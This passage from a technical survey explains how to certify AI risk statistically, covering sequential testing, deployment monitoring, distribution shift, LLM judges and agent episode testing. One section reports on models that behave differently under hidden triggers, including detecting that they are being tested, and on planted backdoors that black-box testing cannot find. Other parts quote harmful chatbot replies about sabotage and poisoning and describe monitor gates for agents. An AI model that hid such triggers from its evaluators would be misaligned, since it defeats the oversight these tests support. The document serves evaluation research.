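| 60, from three questions that fail every time | 0.037 | 0.076 |
| 60, from 60 questions that fail once each | 0.037 | 0.059 |

The bound is well above 0.037 even in the last row, where failures are spread as evenly as possible. With a hundred questions, we can't rule out that 2% of all questions always fail, and more answers to the same questions don't help. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the benefit of repeated answers for pass-or-fail scores when the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance of the mean score by a third, and six reduce it by five ninths, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Using 20 times as many questions would reduce it by 95%.

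Test questions can also depend on one another when they share a source. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error for DROP 3.05 times as large on results from Anthropic's models. For MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, the standard error was 1.88 times as large.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a common shortcut for grouped test cases, which is to divide the number of cases by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average group size and $\rho$ the correlation within groups. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal size. But the shortcut is an approximation for variances, and Kaur warns against using the result in Clopper and Pearson's formula. A clean sample also has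 no variation from which to estimate $\rho$. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that normal-approximation intervals fail on small grouped tests even with corrected standard errors, and reports no known non-Bayesian alternative that is readily available. Averaging within groups provides such an alternative if the tester draws the groups independently and wants the average loss per group.

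The average loss over customers can differ from the average over questions. Suppose 90% of customers ask one question each and get harmless answers, while the other 10% ask 11 questions each, with an expected loss of 0.1 per question. The average over customers is 0.01, but the average over questions is 0.055. A tester who wants the average over questions should draw individual questions at random from everything customers send.

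Some published results leave unclear which unit was counted. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that get a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one of its responses was harmful, the rate per response can't be higher than the rate per prompt, so the upper end of the interval applies to both.

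### Checking until the result passes

Suppose the company scores one new answer a day, recomputes Clopper and Pearson's 95% limit each time, and stops and issues a certificate when the limit falls below 5%. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, any certificate it issues is false. The limit first falls below 5% on day 59 if there have been no failures, on day 93 if there has been one, on day 124 if there have been two, on day 153 if there have been three, and on day 181 if there have been four.

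| Last day of testing | Chance of a false certificate by then |
|---|---|
| 59 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 10.6% |
| 181 | 11.7% |

On any single day, the chance that the limit is too low is at most 5%, but the company can try many times. If it never gave up, it would eventually get its certificate with probability 1.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of bounds $U_1, U_2, \dots$ that are all correct together with the stated confidence:

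$$P(R \le U_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The tester can check the results after every case and stop at any time. One way to build a sequence of bounds that allows this is to divide $\delta$ among the checks, for example by giving check number $i$ a share of $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$, since these shares add up to 1. The resulting bounds are looser than necessary because successive checks use nearly the same data. At the 30th check, a clean sample would give a bound of about $10.3/n$ instead of $3/n$.

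The betting bounds, in which each bet depends only on earlier losses, already form a confidence sequence, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$. If the company makes the largest possible bet against a failure rate of 5%, its wealth passes 20 after 59 cases without a failure, the same number that Clopper and Pearson's limit needs to fall below 5%. But the first failure reduces its wealth to zero, so it cannot try again on day 93. With smaller bets, the company keeps some wealth after a failure but takes longer to reach 20 if there are none.

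Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated up to 1,000 pass-or-fail observations with a mean of 0.6 and computed lower bounds on the mean with a 10% error allowance. The normal approximation and the betting bound both stayed within the allowance when checked once. Under continuous checking, the normal approximation soon exceeded it, but the betting bound did not.

### Monitoring after deployment

Their main use for confidence sequences is an alarm for deployed models. The procedure is as follows:

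1. Before deployment, compute an upper bound $\hat U$ on the expected loss from a test sample, with error probability $\delta_S$.
2. Choose a tolerance, which is the increase in expected loss that is still acceptable.
3. After each new case, compute a lower bound $\hat L_t$ on the average expected loss since deployment, from a confidence sequence with error probability $\delta_T$.
4. Raise an alarm if $\hat L_t$ exceeds $\hat U$ plus the tolerance.

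If the loss has not risen by more than the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if at least one of the bounds is false. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$. The distribution of deployment cases can keep changing, as long as the cases are independent and the tester uses a confidence sequence that allows the mean to vary. The simplest betting bounds don't allow this, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a version of the empirical Bernstein bound for drifting data.

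They tested the alarm on small, distorted pictures. For a network that recognised handwritten digits, they tolerated an increase of ten percentage points in the error rate. The distortions included blurring the digits and drawing zigzags over them, but over 50 runs only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently set off the alarm, although this distortion would trouble people least. A second model gave each photograph a set of possible labels. The target was for 10% of the sets to miss the right label, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the densest consistently set off the alarm. An alarm for any change in the data would have gone off for harmless distortions as well as harmful ones.

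The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. The company's 100 cases give an upper bound of 0.078 at 97.5% confidence. With a tolerance of 0.05, the alarm would sound only if the lower bound exceeded 0.128. If the expected loss had risen from 0.03 to 0.12, the alarm would have at most a 2.5% chance of ever sounding.

The average since deployment also reacts slowly to change. If the expected loss is 0.01 for the first 10,000 cases and then jumps to 0.2, the average passes 0.06 only after about 3,570 more cases. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of these tests does. This guarantees that false alarms are at least $1/\delta$ cases apart on average. For $\delta = 0.05$ that is only 20 cases, so an operator would need a much smaller $\delta$.

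The alarm also requires someone to score at least some of the deployed system's outputs. Later work keeps the same structure. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to track bounded losses under arbitrary change, and *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the alarm to models that keep adapting after deployment.

### The worst case for a given difference

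Before deployment, a tester has to state how much deployment conditions could differ from test conditions. Without that assumption, a test with no failures puts no limit on the expected loss in deployment. As Kaur points out, all the failures could occur on inputs that almost never appear in the test but make up nearly all of those in deployment.

The usual measure is the total variation distance $\tau$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. For losses between 0 and $B$, the expected loss is the area under the curve of the probability of exceeding $x$, so

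$$E_{\text{dep}}[L] = \int_0^B P_{\text{dep}}(L > x)\,dx \le \int_0^B \big(P_{\text{test}}(L > x) + \tau\big)\,dx = E_{\text{test}}[L] + \tau B.$$

The correction can't be smaller in general, because if deployment replaces a share $\tau$ of harmless cases with the worst possible ones, the expected loss rises by exactly $\tau B$.

The company's bound of 0.070 becomes 0.080 for $\tau = 0.01$ and 0.120 for $\tau = 0.05$. If the largest possible loss is $1,000,000, a distance of 0.01 adds $10,000 per answer to the bound. For the average of the worst 5% of cases, the correction is $\tau B/0.05$, so a distance of 0.05 adds the largest possible loss, $B$, and makes that bound useless.

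The company can't measure $\tau$ from samples, even large ones. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) explains that, without assumptions about the distributions, any upper confidence bound on this distance is trivial, although lower bounds are possible. Samples can therefore show that two distributions differ, but not that they are close. For example, if every customer's message contains the date, no message from last month could also appear next month, so $\tau = 1$.

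The derivation needs only a weaker assumption, that the probabilities of exceeding each loss $x$ in the test and in deployment never differ by more than $\tau$. This allows the dates to change. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) makes this assumption to widen a confidence band for the whole distribution. Checking the assumption would require scored cases from deployment, and a company with enough of these cases could compute its certificate directly from them.

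A similar correction applies to conformal risk control. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the expected loss by the target plus $B$ times the sum of the distances between the new case and each calibration case. With 100 calibration cases, each at a distance of 0.05, this adds $5B$ to the target. If the calibration cases are i.i.d. and the new case is independent of them, the argument above adds only $0.05B$, because the setting depends only on the calibration cases. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) replaces the sum with a weighted average, so a tester can give less weight to cases from conditions that have since changed.

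### Reweighting by a known ratio

If the company knows how deployment will differ, it doesn't have to assume the worst. Suppose 10% of its current customers write in Portuguese, and a new market will raise that to 40%. The company can give each Portuguese question a weight of $0.4/0.1 = 4$ and every other question a weight of $0.6/0.9 = 2/3$. In general, the weight $w(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in deployment divided by its probability in the test, and

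$$E_{\text{dep}}[L] = E_{\text{test}}\big[w(X)\,L\big].$$

This works if every input that occurs in deployment can also occur in the test, and if the loss on a given input has the same distribution in both. The second condition, called covariate shift, would fail if a change in the law made a previously correct answer harmful.

The weighted losses are again i.i.d. and bounded, but their maximum is $B$ times the largest weight. For the company, it rises from 1 to 4. What this does to Gaffke's bound depends on which customers got the bad answers:

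| The company's 100 cases | Weighted mean loss | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Without reweighting | 0.03 | 0.070 |
| All five bad answers in Portuguese | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| All five bad answers in other languages | 0.02 | 0.14 |

In the last row the mean falls, but the bound doubles because the sample contains only about ten Portuguese questions, which now represent 40% of use.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) instead keeps each case with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. The company would keep all ten Portuguese questions and about 15 of the other 90. The kept cases are an i.i.d. sample from the new market, so any bound applies to them, but there are only about 25.

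Reweighting test cases to match deployment can require a very large sample. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, in a fairly general setting, accurate estimation by reweighting requires about $e^D$ cases, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the deployment distribution from the test distribution. For sequences, the divergence adds up over the steps. If the divergence between two versions of a language model averages only 0.01 per word, it reaches 10 for answers of 1,000 words, and reweighting requires about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, cases.

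If the company has to estimate the weights, it must allow for the error. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) computes confidence intervals for the weights and takes the worst case within them. Suppose the company has collected 1,000 unscored questions from the new market, 400 of them in Portuguese. At 97.5% confidence, the share of Portuguese questions in that market is at most 43.1%, so the weight on Portuguese questions is at most 4.31. If the company also computes Gaffke's bound at 97.5%, both bounds hold with probability at least 95%. When all the bad answers are in Portuguese, the certificate rises from 0.28 to 0.34.

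This burden is modest because the company needs only one proportion. When inputs vary continuously, the guarantee for estimated weights in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* requires smooth distributions, and the tester again has to assume this smoothness.

### Systems that change their own data

Deploying a new version of a system often changes the cases it receives. An assistant that gives different answers gets different follow-up questions, and a treatment policy that prescribes different doses changes the condition of the patients it treats next. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* cites the view that shift is a sign of success, because an effective model should change the world around it.

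In one respect this shift is easier to handle, because the developer can often calculate the weights exactly. Suppose an old version recorded the probability of each action it took. For a sequence of actions, the weight of the new version relative to the old one is

$$\rho = \prod_{j} \frac{\text{probability of action } j \text{ under the new version}}{\text{probability of action } j \text{ under the old version}}.$$

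The environment's own probabilities cancel, so the developer doesn't need to know them.

Chandak and colleagues use these weights to bound the whole distribution of outcomes under the new version. They estimate the share of outcomes at or below $x$ by adding the weights of those outcomes and dividing by $n$. They then bound this share at several chosen points, dividing $\delta$ among the points, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band does not apply to an estimate whose steps have unequal heights and may add up to more than 1. The resulting band gives bounds on the mean, the quantiles and the CVaR, as in Quantile Risk Control.

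Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a recommender system and a navigation task. The bounds cover the mean, the median, the CVaR and other such quantities at once, yet those on the mean were competitive with a method designed for the mean alone. Bounds on the CVaR needed more data to tighten than bounds on the median. The main limitation is the length of the sequence, because, as they note, the variance can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If each of ten decisions can have a ratio as high as 2, the largest weight is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

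Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid large weights by limiting how far the new version may depart from a safe one. Let $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the safe version takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ the same for the new version. They deploy a mixture of the two in which each action has a probability proportional to

$$\min\big(\pi(a \mid x),\; c\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big).$$

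Suppose the safe version gives a risky answer 1% of the time and the new version gives it 30% of the time. With $c = 5$, the cap for this answer is 5%. If all other answers keep their combined probability of 70%, the total is 75%, and rescaling gives the risky answer a final probability of 6.7%. As $c$ increases, the system can behave less like the safe version and more like the new one.

To choose $c$, the developer starts with the smallest value and raises it step by step. At each step, the developer reweights the losses recorded under earlier versions and adds one imaginary case with a loss of $B$ and the largest possible weight. The process stops before this weighted average exceeds the target $\alpha$. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected loss of the deployed system is at most

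$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,s,$$

where $s$ limits the average relative change in $c$ when one calibration case replaces another. With $B = 1$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $s = 0.1$, this is 0.145, nearly three times the target. Like conformal risk control, the method provides a guarantee on average over calibration samples, not with probability $1-\delta$.

It also assumes that the situations the system encounters don't change for other reasons, and that the safe version's true expected loss is at most $\alpha$, which itself needs a certificate. The theorem uses exact weights, but these take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

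In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. A sequence that broke the problem's rules received a loss of 1. Without control, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. The method kept this share under control, and targets above 0.6 led to slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. Letting more than 60% of outputs fail is reasonable when a failure only wastes a trial, but not when it harms someone.

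### Conditions that the test does not reach

Reweighting can't help if the conditions that cause failures are missing from the test. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) studies systems that behave differently under a hidden condition, called a trigger. The trigger might be snow for a self-driving car tested mostly on dry routes, or any cue a model uses to detect that it is being tested.

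The theorem compares a safe system with an unsafe one. It makes the following assumptions:

- A share of at most $\varepsilon$ of test cases and at least $d$ of deployment cases contain the trigger.
- Without the trigger, the two systems produce outputs with exactly the same distribution.
- With the trigger, their outputs are always distinguishable, and their expected losses differ by $\Delta$.
- The tester draws $n$ independent cases from the test distribution and sees only the outputs.

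Then, for any method of estimating the expected loss in deployment, the expected absolute error for at least one of the two systems is at least

$$\frac{d\,\Delta}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $n\varepsilon$ is at most 1/6, this is at least $5d\Delta/24$.

With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, no test case contains the trigger, and the data look the same for both systems. Any method must then report the same number for both, although their true expected losses differ by at least $d\Delta$. The two errors therefore add up to at least $d\Delta$. This argument gives a stronger constant, 1/2 instead of 1/4.

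Suppose a trigger occurs in 0.1% of the company's test questions and 20% of its customers' questions, and always causes a loss of 1. A test of 100 questions has a 90% chance of containing no trigger. If it contains none and the assistant causes no other losses, the company would certify an expected loss of at most 0.030, when the true value for customers' questions is 0.20. The company would need about 3,000 test questions to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

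This is consistent with the earlier certificates, which assume the same distribution in test and deployment. When the distributions match, $\varepsilon = d$, and a trigger is either common enough to appear in the sample or too rare to add much to the expected loss. With 100 cases and $\Delta = 1$, the theorem's lower limit on the error is then always below 0.001. A total variation correction would cover the trigger only if the tester assumed a $\tau$ of at least $d - \varepsilon$, which is 0.199 in the example.

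For testers who choose each question in light of earlier answers, Srivastava proves a lower limit of $\varepsilon\Delta(1-n\varepsilon)/4$. This contains the small share $\varepsilon$ instead of $d$ because the proof scatters the triggers at random over all inputs, which makes them equally rare in deployment on average. For a share of 0.1%, the limit is at most 0.00025, so it is little help in judging whether careful searching can find triggers that are common in deployment. A further theorem obtains a large gap by assuming that whoever supplies the inputs in deployment has a secret key that produces triggers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no tester without the key can then find a trigger in a reasonable time. That result fits a deliberately planted backdoor better than a fault that arises in ordinary training.

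Srivastava also proposes using a probe inside the model to detect the trigger, and correcting the estimated loss for the probe's mistakes. The correction is wrong when triggers are uncommon. Suppose the trigger occurs in 10% of cases and always causes a loss of 1, other cases cause no loss, and the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the trigger is present. The true expected loss is 0.10, but the paper's formula gives 0.012 even with unlimited data.

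The theorems describe the worst systems one could construct, and Srivastava acknowledges that they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. Snow is an ordinary distribution shift, which a tester can fix by adding snowy routes to the test. A model that recognises tests is a harder problem because the trigger is present in nearly all of deployment and absent from every test, so more test questions of the same kind would not reveal it.

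The company can avoid this by scoring a random sample of the answers its assistant has already given to customers. Because the company selects these answers after the assistant has given them, the trigger is on average as common in the sample as in use. If the trigger caused a loss in 20% of answers, the chance of finding no losses in a sample of 100 would be less than one in a billion. However, customers bear any losses that occur while the company collects its sample.

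## Certificates for language models and agents, since 2023

To certify its assistant from a sample of answers, the company first needs a score for how bad each answer was. A picture classifier is right when its output matches the label, but a customer's question can have many acceptable answers that nobody can list in advance. People can read and score 100 answers, but for 10,000 the company will probably use a second language model as a judge. The certificate then covers the judge's scores, which may differ from the harm to customers.

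The company also has to define the population of prompts. It can sample from "questions that customers sent in March", but not from "anything a user might type". And it has to keep the rest of the system unchanged, including the model version, the hidden instructions that precede each question, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A change to any of these can change the loss distribution.

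### Choosing instructions by their certified risk

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, treat the hidden instructions as an adjustable setting. The tester lists candidate instructions, scores the model's answers to a sample of user queries under each, and computes an upper bound on the chosen risk. The method keeps the set $\hat P$ of candidates whose bound is below a target $\alpha$, with the guarantee

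$$P\big(R(p) \le \alpha \text{ for every } p \in \hat P\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $R(p)$ is the risk under instructions $p$. The bounds come from Learn Then Test for the expected loss and from Quantile Risk Control for the tail. As in Learn Then Test, the tester can then pick the most helpful of the kept candidates using the same sample.

In their main experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 candidate sets of instructions for a chatbot on 3,500 queries. The chatbot was Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model that is now several generations old. The loss was a toxicity score from the classifier Detoxify, and another model scored helpfulness. The goal was to keep the 92.5% quantile of toxicity at or below 0.05 with 95% confidence. On held-out queries, the instructions with the best helpfulness score exceeded the toxicity limit, while the most helpful certified instructions stayed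 within it. When asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the chatbot suggested using a bomb if given the first set of instructions, but declined to help if given the certified set.

With a sample this large, comparing 20 candidates loosens the bound only slightly. A Bonferroni correction allows each candidate an error probability of 0.25%, and at that level a loss just below the 94th percentile of the sample is a valid bound on the 92.5% quantile. This bound does not limit the losses on the worst 7.5% of answers.

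The choice of loss is a bigger weakness, because Detoxify scores the chatbot's reply without the question. In one example from the paper, a user asks for the best way to poison a large water supply, and the chatbot politely offers to help and asks what kind of poisoning the user has in mind. Little in that reply alone would lead a classifier to label it toxic. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on a loss function that measures quality accurately.

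They also extended the method to shifted prompts. They had 40,000 scored examples of ordinary queries and 38,961 unscored queries from people trying to provoke harmful answers. Using estimated weights, they selected scored examples that resembled the hostile queries, then widened the bound to allow for errors in the weights. For the median toxicity under one fixed set of instructions, the results were:

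| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound that ignores the shift | 0.00078 |
| Bound that allows for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Observed on hostile queries | 0.00083 |

The first bound was narrowly false. The second held but was about 19 times the observed median. It also assumes that a given query has the same loss distribution in both populations. The median is an odd risk to certify for hostile queries, because half of the answers can be arbitrarily worse than the median.

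### Setting a machine's cut-off from human ratings

Chen and colleagues' tail risk method uses machine scores in deployment but certifies human ratings. For each calibration question, the language model writes several candidate answers, and people rate all of them. At a cut-off $\lambda$, the system may use any candidate with a machine score below $\lambda$. The loss for that question is the worst human rating among those candidates. If there are none, the system declines to answer and the loss is 0.

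Raising the cut-off $\lambda$ can only add candidates, so it never lowers this loss. The tester can therefore use the procedure of Bates and colleagues with a bound on the CVaR. The guarantee holds even if the machine's scores disagree with human judgments, but poor scores require a strict cut-off, so the system must generate more answers to find one that passes.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts, with 40 answers to each from LLaMA 2 7B. The original Detoxify model stood in for human raters, and versions of it retrained on biased data stood in for the machine rater. Rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. The realised CVaR stayed within the target, and the system had to generate fewer answers when the two agreed more closely. The experiment shows that the calibration can correct for a known kind of machine error, but it does not show how real reviewers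 would differ from a machine.

Their advice for deployment, to generate answers until one passes the cut-off, also departs from the theorem. In calibration, if no candidate passes, the system declines the question and the loss is 0. A system that keeps generating candidates will eventually answer that question, perhaps badly. To keep the guarantee, which is only approximate in small samples, the operator has to stop after the same number of candidates as in calibration and decline if none has passed.

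### Adding the judge's error to the bound

Let $L$ be the loss that a careful human reviewer would assign to an answer, and $S$ the judge's score for it. Then

$$E[L] = E[S] + E[L-S].$$

If the company knows an upper bound $b$ on the average error $E[L-S]$, it can add $b$ to its bound on the judge's scores to get a certificate for the human loss. The judge's scores alone aren't enough to find $b$, so the company also needs people to score a random sample of the answers. Gaffke's upper bound applies directly to the differences $L-S$, because none of them exceeds $B$ and the bound needs no lower limit.

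Suppose a judge scores 10,000 answers and finds losses in the same proportions as in the company's original 100. People then check some answers and agree with the judge every time. With 97.5% confidence for each of the two bounds, the certificate holds with 95% confidence:

| Answers checked by people | Bound on the average error | Certificate from the judge and the checks | Certificate from the human scores alone |
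|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.032 |

Even if the judge agrees with people on all 100 checks, it barely improves the certificate. Those checks can't rule out that the judge misses serious failures in 3% of answers, which is as large as the loss the company is trying to measure. If people found one failure with a loss of 1 that the judge had scored 0, the bound would rise to 0.087, which is worse than the bound without the judge.

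A judge is more useful when failures are common and its mistakes are rare. If 30% of answers fail, 1,000 human scores alone certify a failure rate of at most 0.325. Adding 10,000 judged answers lowers the bound to 0.313, again assuming complete agreement.

The judge's average error also depends on which system it is scoring. If the company compares 20 sets of instructions, the judge may be accurate on 19 and miss a kind of mistake that the twentieth tends to cause. Choosing the set with the lowest judged loss then favours the twentieth. The company therefore needs human scores for answers from the version it chooses.

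For pass-or-fail losses, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, model the judge by two rates. The true positive rate $t$ is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate $f$ is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. If the real failure rate is $r$, the judge flags a share

$$r_J = f + (t-f)\,r.$$

To certify that $r$ is below $\alpha$, the tester checks whether $r_J$ is below $f + (t-f)\alpha$. With $t = 0.9$, $f = 0.05$ and a target of 5%, this threshold is 9.25%. When failures are rare, a small error in $f$ causes a large relative error in the estimated failure rate. If the judge flags 9% of answers, the formula gives a failure rate of 4.7%, but if $f$ is really 0.03, the failure rate is 6.9%.

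Feng and colleagues estimate both rates from a small set of human labels and lower the threshold to allow for the uncertainty in these estimates. In their comparisons, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers, every practical method was less likely to certify a safe model than a test given the judge's true rates. They call this difference the "oracle gap".

They state that their test limits false certificates at every sample size, but its margin uses a normal approximation, which gives zero uncertainty in both rates when the judge agrees with people on every labelled answer. Suppose a model fails in 6% of cases, and the judge catches 70% of failures and never flags a good answer. With 100 labelled answers, there is about a 16% chance that the sample includes some failures and the judge catches all of them. The test then treats the judge as perfect and almost always certifies a failure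 rate below 5%. The chance of a false certificate is therefore about 16%, although the test is supposed to limit it to 5%.

Exact limits on $t$, $f$ and $r_J$ would restore the guarantee, but they can be loose. For example, if people find five failures and the judge has flagged all five, Clopper and Pearson's method certifies only that the judge catches at least 55% of failures.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, also estimate the failure rate together with the judge's two rates, but restrict those rates to intervals computed from the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all answers alike, and by up to about 30% when they modelled the judge separately at different confidence levels. They use 75% intervals, which can easily miss the true rates, and acknowledge that wrong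 intervals bias the result and wide ones help little. The lower error can be worth the risk of bias for an estimate, but the method does not give a certificate.

### How often a certificate is possible

Some language model outputs have a form that can be checked without a judge. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, June 2026) tested four tasks with such outputs: finding names in text, filling in the fields of a JSON record, answering factual questions, and answering multiple-choice questions. The six models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered only when a confidence score was above a threshold. Kotte set the threshold on 60% of the data and tested it on the rest, aiming to keep the expected loss among answered cases below a target with 90% confidence.

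A simple argument shows how many cases a model must decline. Let $\mu$ be the expected loss if it answers everything, $M$ the largest loss that can occur, and $p$ the share of cases it answers. The answered cases contribute at most $\alpha p$ to $\mu$ if the model meets the target, and the others contribute at most $M(1-p)$. So

$$\mu \le \alpha p + M(1-p), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}.$$

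No statistical method can avoid this limit. A model reaches it only if every case it declines would have had the largest loss. For a target of 0.10 and $M = 1$, the limits were:

| Dataset | Task | Expected loss if the model answers everything | Least share it must decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON-Extract | Filling in fields | 0.033 | 0% |
| MMLU humanities | Multiple choice | 0.333 | 25.9% |
| CoNLL | Finding names | 0.356 | 28.4% |
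| TriviaQA | Factual questions | 0.441 | 37.9% |
| WNUT-17 | Finding names | 0.480 | 42.2% |
| MMLU science | Multiple choice | 0.516 | 46.2% |
| Few-NERD | Finding names | 0.540 | 48.9% |
| NQ Open | Factual questions | 0.804 | 78.2% |

These losses are averages over five of the models. Stronger models have lower losses. Across three sizes of the same model family, the average loss fell from 49% to 36%.

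Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of at most 0.20. Hoeffding's inequality gave a certificate for 51 of them (7.1%), the empirical Bernstein bound for 72 (10.1%), and a betting bound for 80 (11.2%). None of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the test data. Seventy-two of the 80 combinations certified with the betting bound had losses with low variance, as in the JSON task. At a target of 0.40, the best method certified 28% of combinations for finding names, 19% for multiple choice and 13% for factual questions.

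Kotte attributes the low rates at strict targets mainly to the models' high losses. But the limit above does not rule out a certificate for a model that declines some cases. Poor confidence scores explain part of the failure, since several separated good answers from bad ones little better than chance on most datasets.

The search procedure also prevented certificates. It uses fixed sequence testing, starting at the strictest threshold with at least 20 answered cases. For a target of 0.10, even a model with a perfect record needs 150 answered cases to pass with Hoeffding's inequality, 71 with empirical Bernstein and 49 with the betting bound. If the first threshold has only 30 answered cases, the search stops there and certifies nothing, although a looser threshold might have passed. A tester could avoid this by starting at a threshold with a few hundred answered cases, chosen from the confidence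 scores alone, so the 11.2% is not an upper limit on what these models could achieve.

Kotte also moved thresholds from one dataset to another without recalibrating them. The loss among answered cases exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each case did no better. As the paper defines it, however, this method loosens the threshold when losses are high and tightens it when they are low, so its failure is little evidence against adjusting in the right direction. A monitor that declined whenever it could not certify the current risk had no violations, but it requires the correct answer even for the cases it declines.

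### Answered cases and all cases

A certificate for a model that can decline must state which average it limits. If the model answers a share $p$ of cases and declining counts as a loss of 0, then

$$\text{average loss over all cases} = p \times \text{average loss among answered cases}.$$

If a model answers one question in five with an average loss of 0.4, and unanswered questions count as zero loss, its average loss over all questions is 0.08. That meets a target of 0.10, but the average loss for customers who get an answer is four times the target.

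In the earlier example, the company's assistant caused no losses at a confidence threshold of 0.9. Suppose it answered 40 of the 100 questions at that threshold and handed over the rest. The expected loss is at most 0.030 over all questions, but the bound is 0.072 for answered questions because only 40 cases count.

The operator of a hospital's alarm system may care about the average loss over all cases, because it wants to limit total harm. A customer who relies on an answer cares about the average loss over answered cases. Neither average includes the harm from declining to answer, such as a delay in urgent advice, unless the tester assigns a loss to declining.

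### Whole episodes as cases

An agent takes many steps, such as running commands or sending messages, to finish a task. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step depends on what came before, so the steps are not independent cases. A tester can treat the whole episode as one case, as with groups of related questions, and give it a single loss between 0 and $B$. If an agent completes 100 independent episodes of 20 steps each without harm, the tester can certify a harm rate of at most 2.95% per episode, using $n = 100$ because the 2,000 steps are not independent.

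*CORE-RL* (2026) certifies agents trained by reinforcement learning, using Clopper and Pearson's limit on the share of failed episodes. Comparing actions by the same kind of counting takes many runs. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) used Hoeffding's inequality to certify which action gives an agent the best chance of recovering from a failure. When the best action was ahead by 40 percentage points, 128 runs per action gave a valid certificate 97.9% of the time. With a lead of 6 points, which is within the typical range of 5 to 10, 512 runs per action did so less than 0.1% of the time.

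The unit of the certificate also matters when an agent can try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several milestones. The tester starts the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and records whether it passes. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If its success rate were 8.8% at every milestone, the probability of this record would be $0.912^{40}$, or about 2.5%, so the tester can't rule out rates of that size at 97.5% confidence.

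The risk that the agent completes the whole task depends on whether a failure erases its progress. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the record certifies a completion probability of at most 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record certifies that bound for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that an agent in deployment never has a better chance at a milestone than it had from the prepared state, whatever it has done or learned before. The test does not check this assumption.

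### Certifying a change to an agent

Operators often change an agent after testing it. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study how much one can certify about the new agent from the old agent's logs. Their main example is an agent working in an isolated command-line environment. A monitor model scores each proposed command for risk, and a gate can run the command, refuse it or end the episode. Harm means breaking one of four rules, such as the ban on network access.

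In October 2026 they reported a test with 7,200 logged episodes, all from a gate that ran every command. To assess a stricter gate, they replayed each episode up to the first command that the new gate would treat differently:

- If there is no such command, the log already contains the loss.
- If the new gate would end the episode, the loss is the harm so far plus whatever value the operator has declared for stopping.
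- If the new gate would refuse the command and let the agent try again, the log can't show what happens next. The tester has to restore the saved state and run the agent from there, or assume the best and worst outcomes.

Two gates of the last kind gave these results:

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a refused command | 1,032 | 2,929 |
| Possible harm rate from the log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
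| Harm rate from the log and the reruns | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Harm rate in a live test | 0.288 | 0.165 |

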